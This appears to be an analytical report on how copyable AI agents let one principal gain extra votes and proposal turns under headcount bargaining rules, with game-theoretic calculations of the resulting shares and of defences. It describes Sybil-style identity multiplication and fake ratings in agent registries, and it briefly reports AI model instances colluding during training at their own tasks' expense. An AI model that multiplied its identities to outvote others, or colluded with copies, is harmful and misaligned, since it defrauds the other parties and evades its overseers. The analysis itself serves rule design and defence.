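# Copyable AI agents in bargaining that counts heads

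## Copyable agents and rules that count heads

Committees, treaty conferences and online communities often settle joint questions by headcount rules, which give every party the same formal standing: one vote, one veto, or one turn to make an offer. These rules work tolerably well as long as parties are hard to multiply. A state cannot quickly become two states, and a person who turns up twice at the same meeting is likely to be noticed. AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that plan and act on someone's behalf, weaken that assumption because whoever runs one agent can run ten. If the rules admit each agent as a party, the operator gets ten votes while a rival has one. The value of the extra votes and their effect on everyone else's chance of a deal depend on the voting rule and how it defines a party.

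### Five principals and one pie

Suppose five principals, A, B, C, D and E, must divide a pie of size 1. A principal is the person, organisation or independent AI system whose interests an agent serves. B, C, D and E each send one agent under one identity, which is a name or account that the rules treat as one party. A enters with k identities, so there are N = k + 4 parties but only five sets of interests. With k = 1, this is an ordinary negotiation among five parties. With k = 3, there are seven parties, and three of them represent A.

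An offer is a list of shares that add up to no more than 1. Under unanimity, it passes only if all N identities accept. Under simple majority, it needs more than half of them, which means three of five when k = 1 and four of seven when k = 3. *Orchestrating Organizational Politics* (2024), a model of bargaining over a fixed surplus, represents both rules by the number of votes an offer needs, including the proposer's own. Unanimity requires N votes and simple majority requires ⌊N/2⌋ + 1. If only 1 vote is required, the proposer decides the division alone. Under both unanimity and majority, the required number grows with N, so A's extra identities increase the number of votes needed as well as supplying votes.

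If the talks fail, each principal receives a disagreement payoff. The surplus is what agreement yields beyond the sum of these payoffs. In the basic example, all five payoffs are zero, so the surplus is the whole pie. If A could earn 0.2 alone and the others nothing, the surplus would be 0.8. A's disagreement payoff stays at 0.2 however many identities A uses, because adding an agent does not give A another factory or bank balance.

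A headcount rule also affects who makes the offers. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025), an experiment in the tradition of Baron and Ferejohn's 1989 model of legislatures, one of three players is picked at random each round to propose a division of a dollar, and the game ends when a simple majority accepts a proposal. The proposal right, meaning a player's chance of being picked, is valuable. In some versions of the game, the order of proposers alone determines who ends up weakest, regardless of what the players would get by default. A headcount rule gives each of the N identities a 1/N share of the proposal right, so A's k identities together hold k/(k + 4) of it, which is one fifth with one identity and three sevenths with three.

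A's identities form a bloc if they act together for A's total payoff and do not care which of them receives the slice. Assuming that AI agents behave this way needs some defence.

Researchers already put language models through such procedures. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), majority rule passed a change in 15 of 24 conflict cases, while unanimity passed only two in 24, both of which benefited everyone. The choice of rule made a large difference even without copied agents.

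### What changes when the delegate is software

A company could always send more people to a negotiation, but each delegate needs a salary and a briefing, and may form private opinions about the deal. It could also set up subsidiaries, but that takes paperwork and leaves records. Another AI instance needs only computing time. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) write in *How to Count AIs* that starting a new instance is "millions of times" easier than stealing a human identity or creating a corporate one. The figure is rhetorical, but it is hard to dispute that starting an instance is easier. They also point to Kimi K2.5, a commercial model whose developer advertises swarms of up to 100 sub-agents for a single task.

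Copying an agent adds a vote under a headcount rule only if the rules admit the new instance as an additional party. Where admission is open, both running the instance and having it admitted are cheap. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the standards under which agents obtain accounts on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and describes one proposal, ERC-8126, that lets agents register themselves. Most of these standards are still drafts, and creating a simple programmable account costs about 18 times the fee for an ordinary transfer. That cost does not depend on how much influence the account brings.

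*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents maintain together, limits the influence of newcomers. Every new identity starts at a minimum weight and gains more only through contributions that pass review. An attacker with m identities therefore starts with m times the minimum. The paper acknowledges that when a program can create thousands of agents at almost no cost, m can grow until the newcomers together outweigh the established members.

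Besides being cheaper to add than a human colleague, a copied agent can join the delegation already knowing what the principal wants, which a human would have to learn. How much it knows depends on what the operator copies, and Arbel and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. If the operator copies only the weights, the numbers fixed by training, the new instance shares the original agent's general dispositions but has none of A's instructions. If the operator also copies the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model, the new instance has those instructions too. Copying the whole conversation so far also gives it everything the original agent has learned in the negotiation, which might include the smallest share that A would accept.

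Copies often act as a bloc, but not automatically. Arbel and colleagues borrow from philosophy the notion of an indexical goal, which is fulfilled only if the agent itself fulfils it. A climber who wants to stand on Kilimanjaro, for example, does not achieve that goal when a friend reaches the summit. If three identical agents are told to "win the largest share you can", each may read the instruction as being about its own share, which makes them rivals with the same opening position. They have no reason to compete with each other if they are told to maximise A's total instead.

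Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, treat this as an open empirical question. They discuss recent incidents in which OpenAI models helped one another during training runs, often at the expense of an individual instance's own task. The models may have valued the group's success for its own sake, or they may equally have cooperated because near-duplicates have similar goals and can guess each other's moves. If a copy's reward is opposed to its own, an agent that values the group should keep helping that copy, while an agent that was merely pursuing a shared goal should stop. The public evidence on the incidents is not enough to tell which explanation is right. In their own simulations, Perrault and Wilder found that changing the framing of the task, or the role it suggested to the agent, could change behaviour dramatically. This is mildly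 good news for A, because A writes the instructions, and a clear instruction to serve A's total may do more to keep the copies acting as a bloc than their identical weights do.

### What counts as one party

Suppose that A runs three instances, each under its own identity, while B, C, D and E run one each. A and B use the same commercial model, C and D use another, and E has a model of its own. Counting running instances gives seven parties, and A holds three of the seven votes. Counting underlying models gives three parties, and A shares one vote with B, who wants the same slices of the pie. Only counting principals gives five parties with one vote each.

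Counting by model fails here in both directions. It counts rivals as one if they happened to buy from the same supplier, and A can easily get around it by moving one of the three agents to a fourth model, which raises the headcount again. Fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model through further training, makes the unit even vaguer, because someone would have to decide how much adjustment produces a new model.

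Running instances are hard to count because it is unclear where one begins and ends. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews philosophers' proposals for what the individual behind a chatbot is. A particular piece of hardware does not work, because no single machine maps neatly onto one conversation. A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever machines serve it. A thread is a chain of such instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before. If a service switches from a standard model to a reasoning model halfway through, there have been two virtual instances but one thread. The paper favors the virtual instance, but someone allocating votes would presumably prefer a count that does not change mid-session.

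Dividing a pie doesn't require settling questions in the philosophy of mind. The division depends on whose payoff each vote serves, and Arbel and colleagues build their legal argument on a similar idea. They use "thin identity" to mean linking an AI's actions to a human principal, and "thick identity" to mean sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals of their own. They illustrate thick identity with identical twins. If one twin is indifferent to the other's fate, a penalty that falls on the wrong twin deters nobody. If both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, the law should treat them as one agent. By that test, A's three copies are one party when they act as a bloc. If they were instructed to compete against each other, they would be separate agents, though they would still have a single principal.

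Registries do not usually record any of this. In the formal model that Xia and colleagues use, an agent consists of an identifier, a set of keys, a list of capabilities, a reference to its underlying model, and a level of autonomy. Two agents can reference the same model, and none of the five entries names a principal.

### Empty accounts, working copies and split weights

An extra identity need not have an agent behind it. A can open twenty accounts and have one script press "accept" on all of them. Such a fake account can vote, but unlike a real copy, it cannot argue, answer an unexpected question or do any work that an agreement assigns to it. The threat model in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes a swarm of many distinct, individually valid agent identities from the impersonation of one registered agent with stolen credentials.

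A pure headcount rule gives an empty account and a working copy the same vote, so the difference between them matters mainly for defence. Testing whether an agent is running behind each account will remove the empty accounts but not the copies. Real copies also use computing time and may contribute something in return, which gives A an argument for admitting them that empty accounts do not.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studies agents in a blockchain registry under the ERC-8004 standard and distinguishes registered agents that offer a service from entries that lack even a web address. On one of the blockchains it covers, 81% of the agents with a working service had ratings that included feedback flagged as coming from false identities, the highest proportion in any category. The manipulation was concentrated among the agents that customers were most likely to choose. Even if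 an empty account is worth little by itself, it may be useful to a working agent that it rates highly.

Copying adds votes, whereas splitting divides a fixed amount among several identities and leaves the total unchanged. When A goes from one identity to three by copying, the total rises from five votes to seven. If the organisers instead allowed A only one vote in all, A could split it by giving each of its three identities a third of a vote.

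Splitting can still benefit a voter. In *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) start with three voters of weight 2 each and let one split into two voters of weight 1. They measure power with the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which a given voter brings the total weight up to the quota. Before the split, each voter has a power of 1/3. The effect of the split depends on the quota.

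- With a quota of 6 every voter is indispensable, before the split and after it. Four indispensable voters have 1/4 each, so the splitter's two names together hold 1/2.
- With a quota of 5 the two full-weight voters need only one of the halves, and neither half is indispensable. The splitter's power drops to 1/6.
- At a quota of 4 the split changes nothing, and the two halves together keep 1/3.

The quota of 6 is equivalent to unanimity. When everyone must consent, weight is irrelevant, because a third of a vote can block a deal as well as a whole vote can. A fixed total weight therefore protects the other parties under some quotas but not under unanimity.

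### Where the idea comes from

By the 1970s, political scientists knew the effect of splitting as the "paradox of size". Legislatures are a natural example. A party may split in two before an election, and the halves may together keep roughly the same voters but have more or less power than the original party had.

The security term "Sybil attack" dates from 2002, when Douceur described a weakness of peer-to-peer networks in *The Sybil Attack*. These networks protect data by storing copies or fragments of it on several remote computers, on the assumption that the computers are different. Douceur therefore distinguished the entity, the actual machine or operator, from the identity, the lasting label under which others know it. An entity with several identities may end up holding every supposedly independent copy of a file. He called the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack, at the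 suggestion of his colleague Brian Zill, after a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. He also argued that the attack is practically always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities. He took his epigraph from Judith Donath, who wrote that a person can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create", which was a real limit for a human being.

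Game theorists encountered the same problem in auctions and coalitions, where they speak of false names. In 2005, Yokoo and co-authors studied players who can split their skills, rather than their weight, among several identities. For elections, *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) calls a rule strongly false-name-proof if no voter gains by submitting several votes, whether identical or different. A rule that meets this severe requirement must also give voters no reason to misreport their preferences, even when they cast a single vote.

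The subject has since entered government advice on AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), written for the Gradient Institute at the request of Australia's industry department, sorts deployments by how much common governance the agents share. It lists Sybil attacks among the failures of open environments, where no central body can issue identities or exclude anyone. One agent may register itself many times, or take over other agents, and then overwhelm any process that uses the number of agents as a signal. To suggest the scale, the report cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human principals. In its worked example, one agent improves its reputation by vouching for itself under many names. Those false identities have to build up clean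 histories before their praise has much effect, whereas under a headcount rule each identity counts in full as soon as it is admitted.

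## Copies under unanimity

Under unanimity, A's copies cannot outvote anyone, but they can still raise A's share of the pie. How much they raise it depends on how the parties settle on a division. The usual prediction for parties who must all agree is John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution. It is the division that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, where a gain is a party's share minus its disagreement payoff. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) keep this product and allow it to be weighted. In the symmetric version, which fits a headcount rule, each party's gain enters the product once. The figures below for A and its four rivals are this report's own calculations from the published formulas.

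### One slice per identity

Take the basic case first, in which all disagreement payoffs are zero and a party's gain is simply its share. Suppose one identity holds 0.10 of the pie and another holds 0.20. The product of the two shares is 0.0200. If each gets 0.15 instead, the total stays the same but the product rises to 0.0225. In general, replacing two unequal shares g and h by their average raises their product by (g − h)²/4. Any unequal division therefore leaves room for improvement, and the full product peaks when each of the N identities has 1/N. A holds k of the k + 4 identities, so

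A's share = k/(k + 4).

| A's identities (k) | All identities (N) | A's total | Each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1/5 = 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 6 | 2/6 = 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 7 | 3/7 = 0.429 | 0.143 |
| 5 | 9 | 5/9 = 0.556 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 14 | 10/14 = 0.714 | 0.071 |
| 20 | 24 | 20/24 = 0.833 | 0.042 |

The first copy adds the most. Going from k identities to k + 1 raises A's total by 4/((k + 4)(k + 5)), which is 0.133 for the second identity and 0.071 for the fourth. This gain comes equally from the four rivals' shares. A never gets the whole pie, but if copies are free, A always gains by adding another. The rivals can also add copies. If all five principals bring three identities each, each principal again gets one fifth, but fifteen parties are now bargaining.

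The result is the same whether A's copies want separate slices or act as a bloc. If A's total is x, A's part of the product is (x/k)^k when each copy counts as receiving an equal slice, and x^k when each counts as receiving the whole of x. These differ only by a constant factor, so the product peaks at the same division in both cases. Either way, A's total enters the product k times and B's enters once, much as if someone had deliberately weighted the Nash product in A's favour.

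*A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) names the property that fails here. The paper studies bargainers who belong to groups, such as unions or member states, and lists five properties that a solution might have. One of them, coalitional symmetry, requires that each group receive the same total, whatever its size, when the groups divide a fixed pie and nobody has anything to fall back on. The ordinary Nash solution has the other four properties but not this one. Any rule that treats identities alike and hands out the whole pie will likewise give A more for having more identities.

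### Who makes the offers

The Nash solution gives the outcome of bargaining but leaves out the offers and refusals that lead to it. A random-proposer model includes them. It works like the legislative game with random proposers described above, except that every identity must accept the proposal. If anyone refuses, the parties wait a round and draw a new proposer. A slice received next round is worth only δ times the same slice today, where δ, the discount factor, is below 1. Imai solves equations of this kind for two and three players in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*. The same method works for A and its rivals.

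Let p be the chance that the draw selects one of A's identities, and let v be the total that A expects before each round's draw. Assume stationary strategies, meaning that what a party offers or accepts does not depend on earlier rounds. The parties agree at once, so the expected totals of all five principals add up to 1.

1. If an offer fails, A can expect v in the next round, which is worth δv today. A's copies therefore accept any offer that gives A at least δv in total and refuse anything less. Each rival reasons in the same way about its own expectation.
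2. When one of A's copies proposes, it offers the rivals exactly their minimum. Their expectations add up to 1 − v, so buying their consent costs δ(1 − v), and A keeps 1 − δ(1 − v).
3. When a rival proposes, it offers A the minimum δv.
4. Putting the two cases together gives v = p[1 − δ(1 − v)] + (1 − p)δv.

The pδv terms cancel, leaving v(1 − δ) = p(1 − δ), so v = p. A's expected share equals its chance of making the offer. If every identity is equally likely to be drawn, p is k/(k + 4), and the model gives the Nash figure for any discount factor below 1.

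Suppose A has three of the seven identities and δ is 0.9. When a copy of A proposes, each rival accepts 0.129 and A keeps 0.486. When B proposes, A accepts 0.386, the other three rivals accept 0.129 each, and B keeps 0.229. Either way, the proposer's side gets 0.1 more than it would have accepted from someone else. This premium, 1 − δ, goes to the proposer because everyone else would rather concede it than wait. A collects it in three rounds out of seven, and B in one. As the parties become more patient, the premium approaches zero, but A's share approaches 3/7 no matter who proposes, because everyone can foresee how often A would propose if the talks went on.

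The result does not depend on impatience. Bergantiños and colleagues use a version in which delay itself does not reduce payoffs, but each refusal may end the talks permanently. When the parties divide a fixed sum, each player's expected payoff is its disagreement payoff plus its chance of proposing times the surplus. Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, also link the product of payoffs to a discounted model in which the proposer is drawn at random each period, but in their model a smaller group can reach a deal without the others.

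The result depends more on the assumption of stationary strategies. When three or more patient parties must all agree, and their behaviour may depend on what happened earlier, many other divisions can also be equilibria. For instance, B, C, D and E might come to refuse any share under 0.2 because each expects the others to do the same. The formula gives the gain from copying when no such convention has formed. That seems a fair starting point for agents who have just met, but the formula is less reliable for a group with a long history of equal division.

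### Why the extra vetoes add nothing

In the example so far, each new copy gives A another chance to propose and another veto. To test whether the veto is the valuable part, we can keep all of A's vetoes but change how the proposer is drawn. The draw now first selects one of the five principals with equal chances and then, if it selects A, one of A's copies.

Now p is 1/5 whatever k is, so v is also 1/5. With δ at 0.9, B has to offer A 0.18, the same as it has to offer C. This is true whether A has one identity or three hundred, even though each identity can veto the deal. All of A's identities judge an offer by A's total, so they all start to accept at the same amount, and B has to give A only one share. If three unrelated principals each had a veto, B would have to give each of them a separate share.

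The gain disappears even if A's copies fail to act as a bloc. Bergantiños and colleagues analyse a procedure that chooses a proposer by drawing a group and then one of its members, while every individual in every group has a veto and wants its own share. When p groups divide a unit pie, each group still gets 1/p. If A's muddled instructions leave its three copies competing with each other, each copy has a 1/15 chance of proposing. With δ at 0.9, each will accept 0.06, so B must still give them 0.18 in total. In these models, a veto is worth what its holder can expect from rejecting an offer and continuing to bargain. If the holder gets nothing without a deal, that expectation comes entirely from the chance of making a later offer. Extra copies add vetoes but don't increase the group's chance of proposing, so they split the same expected share among more agents.

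The order of speaking therefore deserves more attention than the voting rule in setting up talks among agents. Imai notes that a rotation giving every identity a turn has much the same effect as a random draw. He contrasts both with an earlier model he built with Hannu Salonen, in which the first party to refuse an offer makes the next one. In that model, a negotiation between two sides has essentially the same outcome as one between two people, however many are on each side.

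Applied to the pie, that rule removes nearly all of A's advantage. The proposer expects 1/(1 + 4δ), because it must offer each of the other four principals δ times what that principal would get by refusing and proposing next. With δ at 0.9, the proposer keeps 0.217 and each of the others gets 0.196. If the first proposer is drawn by headcount and A holds three of the seven places, A's expected share is 0.205, compared with 0.200 if A had a single identity. A's copies make the opening offer more often, but after that they are no more entitled to propose than B is. This works even if the organisers don't know which identities belong to A, as long as A's copies act as a bloc.

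Extra vetoes can raise a side's share when they belong to people with different interests. *Group bargaining* (Sethi and Yoo, 2024) models two groups that bargain over a fixed surplus, where each group must ratify the deal by its own supermajority. A group's total does not depend on its size, but it rises with the proportion of members who must approve. In a summary of the model, Yoo and Sethi add that a group that delegates bargaining to a few members can expect less. A strict threshold probably helps because the other side has to make the deal acceptable to more of the reluctant members. A cannot gain this advantage by requiring all three of its copies to ratify, because none is more reluctant than the others.

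A could try to make one of its copies more reluctant. Imai observes that when the interests of several players move together, only the "toughest" player's preference matters. If A instructs one copy to refuse anything below 0.4, and the rivals believe the instruction is irrevocable, that copy sets the minimum for the whole bloc. This may well benefit A, but the benefit comes from credible stubbornness. A could have given the same instruction to a single agent, so it has no reason to add identities.

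### The joint-bargaining paradox

Economists found this effect by studying the reverse case, in which bargainers merge. John Harsanyi showed in 1977 that a member of a coalition can do worse than it would have done alone, even though one might expect a united front to be stronger. This result is now known as the joint-bargaining paradox or the Harsanyi paradox.

This effect occurs even in the five-way pie. If B and C bargain separately, they get 1/5 each. If they send one joint negotiator, there are four parties, so the negotiator gets 1/4 and B and C get 1/8 each. A, D and E each go from 1/5 to 1/4 without doing anything. *Bargaining and membership*, by Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, gives the general figures for a pie that everyone must agree to divide. When p groups bargain, each member of a group of size s gets 1/(ps). A member who leaves and bargains alone gets 1/(p + 1), which is more whenever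 there are at least two groups and the member's own group has at least two people.

Copying is the reverse of this merger. The joint negotiator for B and C has one of four places and gets a quarter of the pie. If it registers a second time, it has two of five places and gets 2/5. The same formula gives the gain from copying and the equal loss from merging.

In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Chae and Heidhues treat a coalition as an institutional player and build its preferences from those of its members. Forming such a coalition is unprofitable in pure bargaining, where nothing is gained unless everyone agrees. According to Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, Chae and Heidhues explain this by saying that a group that bargains as one party exchanges several "rights to talk" for a single one, which benefits the outsiders.

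In *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, Vidal-Puga (2005) defines the right to talk as the right to make a proposal. He then restores that right to test whether its loss explains the paradox. Each coalition's chance of having its proposal put to the others is now proportional to its size, whereas in his earlier model every coalition had the same chance.

Vidal-Puga tries both versions on an example with three players, two of whom form a coalition and can earn something without the third. The two would expect 1.135 each if they stayed apart. If their coalition has only the same chance to propose as the lone player, they get slightly less, 1.125 each. If it keeps two chances out of three, they get 1.167 each and the paradox disappears. In the version published in 2012, he extends this result to all convex games, in which a newcomer contributes at least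 as much to a larger group as to a smaller one.

Vidal-Puga also discusses a case very close to an AI copy. Two players divide a pie that needs both of them, and each gets 1/2. A third person with nothing to contribute then joins the second player's side. In the model with proportional chances to propose, the second player now gets 7/12 and the newcomer 1/12, so their side's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The copying formula gives the same share for two identities against a single rival. Vidal-Puga borrows an everyday illustration from Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz, the negotiator who says that he will have to check with his wife. In Vidal-Puga's model, the gain depends on the second chance to propose, although the illustration suggests that it comes from a second veto, since the other party has two people to convince. If the two sides have equal chances to propose, the passive partner changes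 nothing and each side gets 1/2.

He offers this as a reason to take seriously the idea that a player who contributes nothing may still have bargaining power. That is arguable for spouses, but the same property looks like a defect in the rule when the extra player is a program that its principal can create at will.

Some solutions fall between giving each group one right to talk and giving each member one. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) shows that a consistency axiom and a few other requirements leave a family of solutions in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a constant α ≥ 0. At α = 0, size is irrelevant and A gets 1/5. At α = 1, every head counts in full and A gets k/(k + 4). At α = 1/2, A's power grows with the square root of its headcount, so three identities bring it 0.302, compared with 0.429 at α = 1. A still gains by adding more,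 and a hundred identities would bring it 0.714. Within this family, only α = 0 leaves A with no reason to add identities. The axioms do not determine α, so choosing it requires a view about what a head represents.

### When joining forces changes nothing

Imai and Watanabe (2005), in *On the Neutrality of Coalition Formation in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, appear to contradict Harsanyi. They take the random-proposer game over a dollar and add an earlier stage in which players can form coalitions and agree to redistribute their winnings. In equilibrium everyone joins one grand coalition, but each player receives what it would have expected on its own. Imai and Watanabe say in their 2004 working paper that this neutrality holds for payoffs, although the bargaining stage may have many equilibria.

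The disagreement is about what a coalition has to give up. In Harsanyi's case, the members replace their separate seats with one. Imai later wrote that the joint paper's result depended on the assumption that a coalition could choose whether to act as a single player. If it chooses not to, each member keeps its own vote and its own chance to propose, and the members share the proceeds. The number of parties then stays the same, so there is no reason for the coalition's total to change.

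A's three identities are a coalition in Imai and Watanabe's sense. They pool everything they win, but each keeps its own place and takes its own turns. The neutrality result compares situations with the same number of parties, so it does not imply that copying is neutral. Under unanimity, cooperation among the copies adds nothing to A's total. There are seven identities whether or not A's three cooperate, and three unconnected strangers in those places would together get the same 3/7. A's share rises from 1/5 to 3/7 when the rules admit the second and third identities, so a ban on collusion would leave A's advantage intact even if someone could enforce it.

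Imai's follow-up shows that neutrality depends on linear utilities, meaning that each player values every additional cent equally. He considers one such player and two others whose utility grows with the square root of the money they receive. Those two are more eager to settle, and the Nash solution gives them 1/4 each and the first player 1/2. If the pair merges into a single bargainer, its share drops from 1/2 to 1/3, so the paradox returns. Suppose instead that the two stay separate but sign a contract under which one partner's reward rises with the square of their joint takings. That partner then bargains as hard as the first player, and the pair's joint share reaches 2/3, the same as its share of the chances to propose.

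The contract works much like hiring a tough negotiator. A hardly needs such a contract, since it writes its agents' instructions and can tell them to value every unit of its total equally. The example matters more for the rivals, because the formula k/(k + 4) rests on the assumption that B, C, D and E are no more anxious to settle than A is. If they are more anxious, A will get more than the formula predicts.

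All of these results concern pure bargaining. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues themselves describe how two cable operators that negotiate with broadcasters in separate markets can gain bargaining power by merging. A deal in one market does not require consent from anyone in the other, so the operators do not lose a seat in a shared negotiation when they merge.

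### What the others can fall back on

With nothing to fall back on, the rivals can lose almost everything to a principal with enough copies. Their position is much better if they can do nearly as well without a deal. Suppose that each of the five principals has a disagreement payoff of 0.17. Together these come to 0.85, so the surplus is only 0.15. A's copies have no fallback beyond A's own 0.17, and the Nash solution divides the surplus equally among the identities:

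A's total = 0.17 + 0.15k/(k + 4).

With one identity A gets 0.200, the same as in the basic example. With three it gets 0.234, with five 0.253 and with twenty 0.295. However many it adds, A stays below 0.32, its own fallback plus the whole surplus. Each rival's share falls towards 0.17 but never reaches it. A can gain at most 0.12 from copying, or four fifths of the surplus, compared with 0.80 in the basic example. If the draw gives equal chances to principals instead of identities, A gets 0.20 again in the random-proposer model with a risk of breakdown.

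In this calculation, the disagreement payoffs are what the parties are left with if talks collapse, such as the reduced incomes of a firm and a union during a strike. A standing offer from another buyer is different because its holder can leave and take it at any time. In the discounting model, such an offer sets a floor under a party's share and affects the division only when that floor binds. With five identities it does not bind, since patient parties would get 0.20 each. With six, the formula would give each rival 0.167, and any of them would do better to leave and take 0.17. A must therefore give each rival 0.17 and keeps 0.32. This is the same ceiling as before, but A reaches it with its first copy. So a small surplus always limits the gain from copying, though a party may need few copies to reach that limit.

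The rivals may also have a fallback as a group. Vohra and Ray subtract individual disagreement payoffs in the usual way, but they treat what a coalition could secure for itself as a constraint on the final division. Suppose that B, C, D and E would earn nothing separately but could make 0.7 together without A. With one identity, A gets 0.2, which leaves the others 0.8 and no reason to leave A out. With two identities, the formula would give A 1/3 and leave the others 0.667. Because they could make 0.7 without A, A gets only 0.3, and a third identity would not increase that.

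## Copies under majority rule

Under unanimity, each rival could refuse any share below what it would get without a deal. Majority rule removes that protection, because a bare majority can divide the whole pie among its members and leave everyone else with nothing. A's extra identities now help A in a way they could not under unanimity, because somebody may need to offer A a share in exchange for their votes.

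*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) gives the standard model of this kind of bargaining. It is the random-proposer game of the previous section, with the same discount factor δ, except that an offer passes once a majority accepts it. Nobody can amend an offer before the vote. No published paper works out the case of a principal who copies its agent, so the figures below for A and its rivals are new calculations from the published equations.

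### Five equal voters

Suppose n voters have one vote each and an offer needs q votes to pass, including the proposer's own. Let v be what a voter expects to receive before the draw. As before, a voter accepts an offer only if it gives them at least δv. To keep as much as possible, the proposer gives δv to exactly q − 1 others and nothing to the rest, and keeps 1 − (q − 1)δv.

A voter has a 1/n chance of proposing and, since all voters are alike, a (q − 1)/n chance of being one of the partners that someone else pays. So

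v = (1/n)[1 − (q − 1)δv] + [(q − 1)/n]δv.

The terms with δ cancel, leaving v = 1/n. With five principals, a three-vote majority and δ = 0.9, the proposer gives 0.18 to each of two partners and keeps 0.64. Under unanimity, it would give 0.18 to each of the other four and keep 0.28. Each principal expects 1/5 before the draw under either rule, but the final division is far more unequal under majority rule.

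The model does not predict who ends up in the majority. Celik and Karabay (2016) prove in *Veto Players and Equilibrium Uniqueness in the Baron-Ferejohn Model* that many patterns of partner choice give the same expected shares. Proposers might pick their partners at random, or the voters might sit in a circle and each always choose the neighbours on the right. In every such pattern, each voter has the same probability, q/n, of being in the winning coalition.

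These results, like those under unanimity, assume stationary strategies. Celik and Karabay note that without this assumption, five or more sufficiently patient players can sustain any division by threatening to punish whoever departs from it.

### Two or three identities

Suppose A enters with k identities that vote as a bloc, and every identity has the same chance of being drawn to propose. *Legislative Bargaining Under Weighted Voting* (Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere, 2001) suggests that a proposer should have to offer the bloc as much as it would offer k single voters in total. If two single votes can replace a bloc of two, proposers will choose whichever option requires the smaller offer, and this competition should bring the two offers together.

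With k = 2, there are six identities and an offer needs four votes. Suppose the argument holds, so A expects 1/3 and each rival expects 1/6.

1. A's two votes cost δ/3 together, and a rival's vote costs δ/6.
2. When one of A's copies proposes, A needs two more votes. It pays two rivals δ/6 each and keeps 1 − δ/3.
3. When a rival proposes, it needs three more votes. It can buy A and one other rival, or all three of the other rivals. Both cost δ/2, so it has no reason to prefer either and may choose at random. Let x be the chance that it includes A.
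4. A's expected share is then (1/3)(1 − δ/3) + (2/3)x(δ/3). This equals the assumed 1/3 only if x = 1/2.

So the rivals include A half the time. They don't have to agree on this frequency, because any other would undermine itself. If they included A more often, A would expect a larger share than two single voters combined, so it would demand more for its votes and no rival would include it. If they included A less often, A would accept less than two single voters would, and every rival would want to include it.

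With k = 3 there are seven identities, and an offer still needs four votes. A needs only one partner. A rival needs three more votes, which it can get from A alone or from all three other rivals. Either way, it must give up 3δ/7. If a rival includes A with probability x, A's expected share is (3/7)(1 − δ/7) + (4/7)x(3δ/7), which equals 3/7 when x is 1/4. A proposes more often than before, but rivals include it in their offers less often.

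Up to this point, A's share is k/(k + 4), the same as under unanimity. The substitution argument can fail in small groups, but Montero gives an exact condition in *Proportional payoffs in legislative bargaining with weighted voting*, assuming that chances to propose are also proportional to votes. Payoffs can match votes if and only if probabilities can be assigned to the winning coalitions with the fewest votes so that every player is equally likely to be in the coalition that forms. This is possible at k = 2, where each of the five principals is in the winning coalition with probability 2/3, and at k = 3, where the probability is 4/7. Eraslan and McLennan show in *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in coalitional bargaining* that stationary expected shares are unique in games where a winning coalition divides a fixed pie, and their general treatment of winning coalitions covers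 voting blocs.

### A veto at four and control at five

When A adds a fourth identity, there are eight votes in total and a majority requires five. B, C, D and E have four votes between them, so for the first time they cannot pass anything without A.

Montero's condition now fails, because A is in every winning coalition and each rival can be left out. The shares therefore have to be found by solving the equation directly. The draw picks A half the time. If A's expected share is v, each rival's is (1 − v)/4.

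- When A proposes, it needs one rival. It pays δ(1 − v)/4 and keeps the rest.
- When a rival proposes, it must buy A's bloc, which costs δv, and it needs nobody else.

Together these give

v = ½[1 − δ(1 − v)/4] + ½δv,

and solving for v gives (4 − δ)/(8 − 5δ). With δ at 0.9, this is 3.1/3.5, or 0.886. We can check it by going back to the offers. Each rival expects 0.029 and accepts 0.026, so A keeps 0.974 when it proposes. A accepts 0.797 when a rival proposes. The average of 0.974 and 0.797 is 0.886, as it should be.

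The fourth identity therefore more than doubles A's share, from 0.429 to 0.886, although it adds only one vote. With three identities, a rival could turn to the other three if A demanded too much. With four, the rivals can no longer form a majority without A, while A can still choose among four rivals who would each rather accept a small slice than see it go to someone else. If delay did not reduce the value of a deal and A expected 0.6, each rival would expect 0.1. A would keep 0.9 when proposing and receive 0.6 otherwise, for an average of 0.75, so 0.6 was too low. Repeating the calculation from 0.75 gives 0.84, and so on towards 1. Only the loss from delay keeps A's share below 1. A gets 0.636 when δ is 0.5 and 0.987 when δ is 0.99.

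Winter (1996), in *Voting and Vetoing*, had already reached this conclusion for committees in which some members hold a formal veto. In equilibrium, the members without a veto earn nothing. A is in the same position as a veto holder, though no rule grants it a veto. Software agents that can exchange offers in seconds would presumably lose little by waiting, so they are near the extreme end of this range.

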